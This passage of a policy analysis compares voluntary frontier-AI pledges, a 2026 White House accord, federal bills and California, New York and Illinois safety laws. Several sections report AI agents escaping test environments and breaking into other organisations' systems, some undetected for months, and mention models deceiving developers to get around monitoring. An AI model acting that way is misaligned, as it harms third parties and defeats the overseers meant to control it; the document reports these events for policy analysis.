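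Access did improve in those months. The institute published results from its tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. It carried out both evaluations jointly with its American counterpart, which had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August. The timing fits the theory that developers were showing a new British government that it could manage without a law. But Congress was not close to passing a testing law, so something other than a bill must explain the developers' cooperation with the American institute, and the same thing may explain their cooperation with the British one.

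The institute kept its access even as the bill became less likely. Ministers postponed the bill repeatedly during 2025, partly because they were reluctant to move ahead of the Trump administration, and had published no text by the end of the year. The institute still tested Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released it in May 2025, and worked with OpenAI on the safeguards for ChatGPT's agent that summer. This suggests that fear of the bill was not the main reason developers cooperated.

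Developers had other reasons to continue the testing. The institute employs specialists whom a company would otherwise have to hire, and government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that no company has. Testing may therefore have been worthwhile for developers even without a law. A bill would have mattered most for the terms of access. Without one, a developer decides when the testers get a model, for how long and with which safeguards removed, and it can release the model regardless of what they find.

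Britain was still collecting voluntary pledges at the end of 2026. The Dumfries House Principles, ten statements on responsible development, came out of a meeting that King Charles III had hosted in Scotland about two months earlier. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text, so the companies made their pledge to a charity and a monarch, neither of whom can threaten to legislate.

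### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a short document at the White House. It was called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch beforehand.

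The accord calls for four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, a company needs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

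This is close to how large companies already handle their accounts. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm examines them, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. American law requires listed companies to do most of this and punishes executives who certify false accounts. The accord has a similar structure but no such penalties. At signing, it also had no shared standards like the accounting rules that financial auditors use to decide what counts as a failure. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop such standards.

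Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump thought it very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, and that he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse. Trump treated complexity as a reason to let the companies check themselves, whereas Héritier and Lehmkuhl expected it to weaken a government's control over self-regulation.

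The layers were not new for some signatories. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken some of the steps in some form or promised to. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety and security committee since 2024. The outside auditor is the more substantial addition, since some leading developers' frameworks still lacked one.

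### Warner's bill on the same day

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill for an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked it. The bill was so new that it had no number. The table compares its main terms, as given in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), with the accord and the dates the companies later agreed to.

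| Subject | Warner's bill | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | A board in the Commerce Department | The companies, through regular meetings and their own internal standards |
| Force of the standards | Enforceable | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| Government access before release | At least 45 days | Not among the four layers |
| Safety plan | Required of frontier developers | Internal controls, with a roadmap due by the end of 2026 |
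| Incident reports | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security | Not among the four layers |
| Outside audit | Not among the reported terms | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Board of directors | Not among the reported terms | Independent committee that receives the audit reports |

Warner's bill and the accord would both have a developer write down how it controls its models, but a company could carry out the whole accord and meet almost none of the bill's distinctive requirements. The bill would give the government early access and incident reports, and let officials set rules based on that information. Under the accord, the information stays inside the company, and the auditor's findings go to directors whose legal duty is to the company and its shareholders.

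The accord was therefore not a weaker version of the bill. If the companies had been trying to make the bill unnecessary, they would probably have offered something on its central demands, such as 30 days of access or prompt reports of serious incidents. The accord is closer to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which had independent audits, and to the Illinois law that already required them. Those texts may have helped make outside audits a normal thing to ask of a developer. But part of that influence came from an enacted law, and the idea could just as easily have come from financial regulation.

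Cruz objected that the bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. He was negotiating his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar. His objection did not rely on the accord, which Trump posted only late that evening, so he would very likely have objected even if no one had signed it.

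### What brought the companies to the White House

The summer's incidents with AI agents explain the accord better than any bill does. OpenAI had disclosed that during testing its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" closely matches these events. Few people would have put that line in a general safety pledge a year earlier, and Mascellino connects it to the three signatories' disclosures.

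The incidents also gave catastrophic risks their first plaintiffs, because a company whose computers an AI agent has entered can sue now. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, brought partly under a state computer fraud law. Duball also describes a warning in Anthropic's investor prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Better internal controls would help a developer in such a lawsuit whether or not Congress acted.

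At least one developer changed course before it signed. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Holding back a model is among the most expensive safety measures a developer can take, and no pending bill or pledge required it that week. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacks, which gave the company another reason to be seen accepting oversight.

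Public alarm added political pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away, and local opposition to data centres had become a problem for Republicans. The companies wanted the data centres. At the signing, Trump repeated his support for building them quickly and promised that the companies would make large contributions to the communities around them. Nobody has shown that he offered this support in return for signatures, but the companies had so much to gain from the president that they had reason to sign a page of principles even without the threat of a law.

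Trump was also unlikely to make such a threat. On the morning of the signing, he said that he would "never stifle" the technology. He opposed federal legislation, and the Speaker of the House, who stood beside him, offered none. Any bill would have had to get past both of them, so a law was unlikely before the end of the year, and a pledge could not make it much less likely. The pledge could still be worth making for a developer that already had safety staff and a board committee, because the accord required little more than an audit whose scope the developer could largely set itself.

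The strongest argument that the bills mattered is that they made an agreement urgent. Thune, the Senate majority leader, had been negotiating a bill himself, and by Warner's account no senator he had talked to, in either party, thought doing nothing was an option for Congress. Executives could reasonably have worried about 2027, when there would be a new Congress and perhaps more incidents. The bills therefore probably made the companies more eager to be seen signing, while the incidents and the president's preferences decided what they signed. If Congress had had no AI bills in September 2026, the companies would probably still have signed a similar document.

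### The June order on access before release

The Trump administration had already addressed one of Warner's subjects, government access to new models, in a June 2026 executive order. Under the order, the administration asks developers to give the government 30 days of access to their most capable models before public release, and to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access as well. The order also set up a classified process for deciding which models qualify, and the National Security Agency makes the final decision.

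An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* reports that the White House postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation, and that the signed order cut the period to 30 days. According to the White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of models before release.

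According to Washington Technology, the administration changed its approach because new models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, were very good at finding security flaws. That was a response to a capability, just as the accord was a response to incidents, and neither needs a bill to explain it. Warner's bill would have lengthened the period from 30 days to 45 and made it compulsory. The bill would be a plausible reason for a developer to give the government 45 days in late 2026, but a developer that gives 30 is following the order.

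The order also leaves less for a testing bill to add. On the day of the accord, Hawley still argued in the Washington Post that national security testing before release should be mandatory. A voluntary scheme can help such a bill by showing that testing is workable, but it also gives opponents a reason to say no law is needed.

### A start, or a way to finish the discussion

The accord leaves open whether a law should follow, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If the administration had been backing a bill, that sentence would have made the accord an interim code like Canada's. With a president opposed to legislation, the accord works better as a substitute for a law. The people who signed or promoted it disagreed about whether it was an interim code or a substitute.

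Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was not the only thing the companies would ever do and that "this is a start". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it a start and said how to address the risks was still under discussion. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as more or less settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

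Support from outside the government came mostly from people wary of regulation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but noted that questions remained. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety.

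Critics doubted that companies would restrain themselves when it cost them money. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether firms approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improved. The record of earlier pledges supports the critics, at least for promises that outsiders can't check. Companies scored worst on the 2023 commitment to protect model weights, and the accord's internal controls are just as hard to observe.

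House Speaker Mike Johnson's use of the accord largely fits the theory that pledges substitute for laws. Asked about legislation, he praised the companies' "statement of principles" and said only that lawmakers would keep deliberating. But he had favoured self-regulation before the companies signed, so the accord gave him support for his position but did not change it. Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, came closer to treating a pledge as a first draft. He thought the companies might work out rules for themselves that could lead to some sort of certification.

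The accord did not quieten Congress, if that was its aim. Within ten weeks, members had published the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, whose powers to block models go well beyond those in Warner's bill as Roll Call described it. The accord may have made audits easier to legislate, because six of the companies that a law would cover had said in writing that they should be audited.

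### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Trump had spoken of a board of about ten people to oversee the industry. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees companies' financial reporting, so the accord's layers of auditors and directors would have been familiar to him.

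On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and the White House published deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer promise that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. The officials and companies also discussed recent AI discoveries in cryptography.

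Schiff's MONITOR Act came too late to have influenced these dates, but the two House proposals of 19 November could more plausibly have done so. They had put outside verification and government testing back in the news two weeks earlier, and the White House may have wanted to show that its voluntary approach was producing results. It could also have been following up on its earlier accord at an ordinary pace.

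The dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which was hard under the September text. The Seoul deadline suggests that a date can matter, although it did not make every framework good. A developer could satisfy the December terms by signing a contract with an auditor for a narrow review of its paperwork. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

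The companies that had the least in place have the most to change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already employ large safety teams, so they need little beyond the audit contract to meet the first deadline. Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that others use to train models, and SpaceX, whose AI business published its first draft framework only in February 2025, may have to build more. If either names an auditor and publishes a roadmap by the new year, the accord will be the most likely reason. Comparing them with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, would help separate the accord's effect from that of the incidents.

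## How a vetoed California bill became the model for later laws

Several companies that signed the White House accord already have related duties under state law. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, tried to pass a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar to SB 53.

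A successor law is one that reuses text or ideas from a bill that never became law. The failed bill can then affect companies that never worried about it. But when a developer publishes a framework in 2026 because SB 53 requires it, SB 1047 deserves credit only for the parts of SB 53 that would have been missing or come later without SB 1047.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A company that adapted a covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation.

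The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

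Before training began, a developer would have needed security against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers, and the ability to shut the model down fully. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version, and show the attorney general the full one on request. The protocol would have had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it.

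Before releasing a model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally.

Once a model was in use, the bill would have required the developer to review its safeguards every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

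The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer that broke these rules and seek damages and court orders. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

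The bill would also have protected employees and contractors who told the state about dangers. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved new thresholds and audit rules. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and others who could not afford their own.

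### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The bill passed the legislature with broad support, according to Tech Policy Press, although prominent Californians in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had criticised it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how it chose which models to cover. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so a rule for only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He thought any California law needed to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

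Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also thought California might be right to act alone if Congress did nothing. His veto message did not criticise audits, incident reports or the shutdown requirement by name, so developers would have had little reason to think those ideas had been abandoned.

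### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom announced a replacement process on the day of the veto. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024) lists three people he named to help lead work on guardrails for AI: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment. Newsom also promised to keep working with legislators on the subject in their next session.

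The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any particular bill. Its eight principles begin with general advice, such as balancing benefits against risks and using simulations and historical cases as evidence instead of waiting for harm. The later, more specific principles support whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, a system for reporting harmful events, and rules that make companies disclose more about their safety practices and testing. The report summed up this approach as "trust but verify".

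The report also addressed thresholds, the issue that had troubled Newsom most. It argued that thresholds based on computing power or number of users are often imperfect, but that policymakers need them and should be able to update them.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, more than two months before the group released its draft report. The bill's early versions dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, both taken from SB 1047, and he added the transparency requirements in July, after the final report. The Senate approved the bill 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, as the law firm Fisher Phillips reported in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

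*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as building on the expert report, and the group's three leaders endorsed that account. That account suits Newsom because it makes the veto look like a step towards a better law. The order of events supports it for the transparency requirements, but the whistleblower and CalCompute provisions came directly from the vetoed bill.

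### What survived and what did not

Some of SB 1047's wording appears in SB 53. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 1047 had used the same phrase to define its safety and security protocol. The two bills' opening findings about California's lead in AI are nearly identical, and both make an exception for information that people could get elsewhere.

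The framework's contents draw more on what companies were already doing than on SB 1047. SB 53 requires developers to describe their capability thresholds, their security for model weights and their internal governance, all of which were common in voluntary frameworks by 2025. SB 1047 did not explicitly require capability thresholds. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently enough.

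| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the most duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published framework | Required before training | Required, with a review each year |
| Test results | Detailed records, so that others could repeat the tests | Public summary with each new model |
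| Internal use | Risk assessment beforehand | Regular confidential summaries of risk assessments to the state |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Full shutdown | Capability required before training | No requirement |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No general prohibition |
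| Largest penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Mainly employees who work on serious risks |
| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models | Existing state agencies |

SB 53 also set a different legal standard. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, so a court could have found that a developer had followed its protocol and still done too little. SB 53 requires developers to write a framework covering a list of subjects, and mostly holds them to whatever they wrote. A cautious company could therefore face more legal risk than a careless one, because it has made more promises it might break.

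SB 53's penalties are also much smaller. The bill tracker BillTrack50 gives $1 million as the limit on its civil penalties. For the $500 million model in the earlier example, SB 1047's maximum for a first serious violation would have been $50 million.

Incident reporting survived in a narrower form. Under SB 1047, a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour could count as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception, which is new in SB 53, requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

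These changes don't match Newsom's stated objections well. SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, with little regard to what people use them for. Perhaps the expert report persuaded him that such a threshold was acceptable. The weight of the vetoed bill's duties may also have bothered him more than his message suggested, since a crude threshold does less harm when the duties it triggers are light.

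### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows SB 1047's influence more directly. New York's legislature had already passed its bill when Newsom signed SB 53, according to Pluribus News' *Newsom signs California AI safety bill*. Much like SB 1047, that version of the RAISE Act would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it also used a $100 million threshold for computing costs.

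Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will later pass agreed amendments. The accounting firm KPMG reports that the negotiators designed these amendments to match many of SB 53's provisions. The Carnegie Endowment found that the act aligned directly with California's law instead of adding to a patchwork of differing rules. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an oversight office, but dropped an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes that removal to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

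The veto seems to have weakened New York's law as well as California's. Once California had enacted a lighter law, Hochul and the companies could use it as a model for New York's and argue for uniform rules instead of stricter ones. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the same argument for uniformity would have favoured stricter rules.

Illinois restored one of the missing provisions when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. It otherwise closely mirrors SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its whistleblower and basic disclosure duties begin in January 2027. Its framework and audit duties begin a year later, so the law has not yet required any developer to hire an auditor.

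The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws look intentionally coordinated. But Illinois probably didn't get the idea of audits from SB 53, which had none. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits. SB 1047 is a likely source for those proposals, although the idea could also have come from audits of company accounts or from other kinds of safety regulation.

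### What Newsom revived in 2026

On 18 September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies to study some of the provisions that California had dropped. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave them until 16 November to report on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to state law:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs to carry out regular audits and evaluations
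- having such verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control, including the recent cases

Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of these ideas came from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The kill switch corresponds to the shutdown capability that bill required, and the verifiers would do more than its annual auditors. SB 53 had narrowed incident reporting, and the fourth change would undo much of that.

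Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm after the summer's incidents with AI agents. The order cites those incidents, along with attempts by individuals to use AI to make biological weapons. SB 1047 did not cause the order, but it made a quick response easier because the state already had draft language on shutdowns and audits. Newsom could also build on SB 813, which he had signed earlier that month. The California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems. The order gave the state until May 2027 to publish its criteria for the organisations that would do these assessments.

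The recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required only that developers be able to shut a model down. The proposal would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 had only required a developer's protocol to address the possibility of someone using a model to create another dangerous one.

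Standards for every developer would also address Newsom's earlier complaint that a law covering only the largest models would leave smaller ones unregulated. None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

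### Did the veto produce a better law?

In 2024, SB 1047's supporters thought the veto had wasted the best chance of serious regulation. In statements released through the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" with public safety, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said it forfeited the country's most promising opportunity. A year later, Olle's group published *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), which described the new law as the conclusion of a campaign lasting several years. An advocacy group has reason to call any law it sponsored a victory, so this doesn't show that its members no longer wanted SB 1047's stronger provisions.

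The case for the veto is that California learned more before it imposed heavier duties. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to start with structured transparency and build evidence for later rules without freezing a valuable technology. A lighter law was also easier for other states to copy. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois followed it within a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will also matter for AI governance elsewhere.

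This argument explains the transparency rules better than it explains the provisions California dropped. The expert report had recommended third-party evaluation and independent ways to verify companies' claims. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its use of outside assessors but not to use any, so the experts' advice cannot explain why California dropped the audit requirement. The report also gave California no reason to wait two years before studying whether a kill switch was feasible.

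The incidents of 2026 also count against the idea that SB 53 would gather the evidence for stronger rules. A state would want to know about such events, yet Newsom had to ask how to change the definition of an incident to cover them. SB 1047 might have done better because it did not require an injury, but the state would still have had to show that a particular breach increased the risk of mass casualties or a comparable disaster. A 72-hour deadline also has no effect until the company knows what has happened, and according to the September order, some agents' intrusions had gone undetected for months.

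The veto probably left California with a weaker law for at least two years. SB 1047's framework and shutdown requirements would have applied from January 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect, and its audit requirement from January 2026. But SB 1047 might not have stayed intact if it had been signed. Companies could have challenged it in court, and members of Congress who disliked it would have had a stronger reason to pass federal preemption. SB 53 requires less, which gave opponents less reason to fight it, though the Trump administration has still opposed state laws of this kind.

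### Would a similar law have come anyway?

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Wiener would have had little reason to write SB 53, so in that sense the veto led to the later law. It is harder to say whether California would have a law like SB 53 if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047.

Europe provides the best evidence that it would. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. As Zhang and colleagues explain, developers who follow the code must write a safety framework with tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached. They must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. The EU's computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. A developer that sells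 in Europe would have needed to do most of this work without SB 53, so a Californian law requiring a framework would have added little. Zhang and colleagues describe different jurisdictions as reaching similar conclusions independently.

The other American states are weaker evidence. CSIS includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in the emerging consensus, but these came after SB 1047, as did the laws in New York and Illinois, so they cannot show what legislators would have done without it. Calvin said after the veto that the bill had "inspired a national movement", and the resemblance between SB 1047 and New York's original text is some evidence for this. However, two of the matching numbers could have come from elsewhere. The 10²⁶ threshold had already appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, and European data protection law has a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches. The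 ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk is a more distinctive match.

State legislatures were also considering so many AI bills that one on frontier models was likely sooner or later. By July 2026, they had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. If California had not already acted, the agent incidents that summer would have given it a strong reason to do so.

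California would probably have required published frameworks by about 2027 even without Wiener's first bill, SB 1047. The bill and its veto brought the requirement forward to 2026, perhaps by a year or more, because they gave the state a sponsor, an organised coalition, an expert report and a governor who had publicly promised to return to the subject. They also explain the parts of SB 53 that had little to do with European rules or industry practice, most clearly CalCompute.

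### What the failed bill told developers

An unpassed bill can also influence companies by showing them which duties lawmakers are likely to propose again. A developer could have read SB 1047 as a list of future requirements and begun work on them before SB 53 existed. That work would have been a delayed effect of the vetoed bill itself.

SB 1047 was a fairly clear sign that later laws would require safety frameworks, because both houses had passed it and Newsom wrote in his veto message that companies must adopt safety protocols. It was a less reliable guide to timing and detail. A company that prepared in 2024 for every duty in the bill would have found that California required neither audits nor shutdown capability in 2026. That preparation could still prove useful, since Illinois will require audits in 2028 and California may yet require a kill switch, but a company has little reason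 to pay for an annual audit four years early.

Anthropic appears to have expected legislators to take up AI safety again. At the end of October 2024, a month after the veto of SB 1047, it urged governments to act within eighteen months and proposed that laws require companies to publish safety frameworks. It had published its own framework the year before, so treating the bill as a sign of future laws did not require a new practice. Anthropic may have been trying to influence the next bill as much as predict it.

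Other developers appear to have paid little attention to SB 1047's more demanding provisions. The common elements that METR found in their frameworks in 2025 did not include mandatory outside audits or full shutdown capability. If they had, the bill would have been the most likely explanation. Companies might have made preparations that they did not publish, but if they had expected the whole bill to return soon, some of those preparations should have appeared in their frameworks.

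Developers have reacted more visibly to enacted laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework designed expressly to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. Some of those requirements, such as SB 53's regular summaries of risks from internal use, have no close counterpart in SB 1047, so if a company started producing these summaries in 2026, it was not following SB 1047.

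The vetoed bill, SB 1047, was the clearest signal to developers about shutdown capability in 2024, but newer signals have since replaced it. A developer that builds a verified kill switch in early 2027 will have Newsom's recommendations, Becerra's promise and the pending federal bills to consider. SB 1047 could deserve more of the credit only if the developer's records showed that the work began before the incidents of 2026.

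## Lobbying over bills and what companies promised in the process

SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting most serious incidents matches a request Anthropic made in a July 2024 letter to a California Assembly committee about SB 1047. Legislators kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline, but the 15-day deadline became law a year later.

Lobbying can also change what companies do before any law exists. A company that opposes a bill often cites its own safeguards as proof that no law is needed, and critics can then hold it to them. It may propose alternative text and start following it. It may also negotiate the bill down to what it already does. If passed, that version would change little for the company but would force less careful competitors to catch up. But lobbying that makes any law less likely gives companies less reason to prepare for one.

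Bargaining over a bill can lower a developer's expected costs even if it makes the bill more likely to pass. Suppose a bill would require new work that costs a developer 40, and has a 30% chance of becoming law. The expected cost is 12. If the developer negotiates the cost of the new work down to 10, and the bill's chances rise to 60% because it has fewer opponents, the expected cost falls to 6.

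### Anthropic's terms for SB 1047

As it stood in July 2024, SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers would have had to test their models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. The state could have sought large penalties from a developer that failed to do so, even if nobody had been harmed.

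On 23 July, Anthropic wrote that it would not support the bill in that form. It argued that the science was so new that the state could easily prescribe the wrong precautions. Anthropic's own safety framework had proved ambiguous in many places when staff first applied it to a product launch. The company proposed that each developer write and publish its own protocol, with penalties mainly for failing to do so or for lying about it.

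In return, developers would accept more liability after a catastrophe. If a weak protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share responsibility, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal. It wrote that a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, but that a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help.

The table compares its main requests with the amendments that a committee adopted on 15 August. The descriptions of the amendments come from Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and a later letter from Anthropic.

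| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished; an existing agency took over its main duties |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk; court orders still possible earlier |
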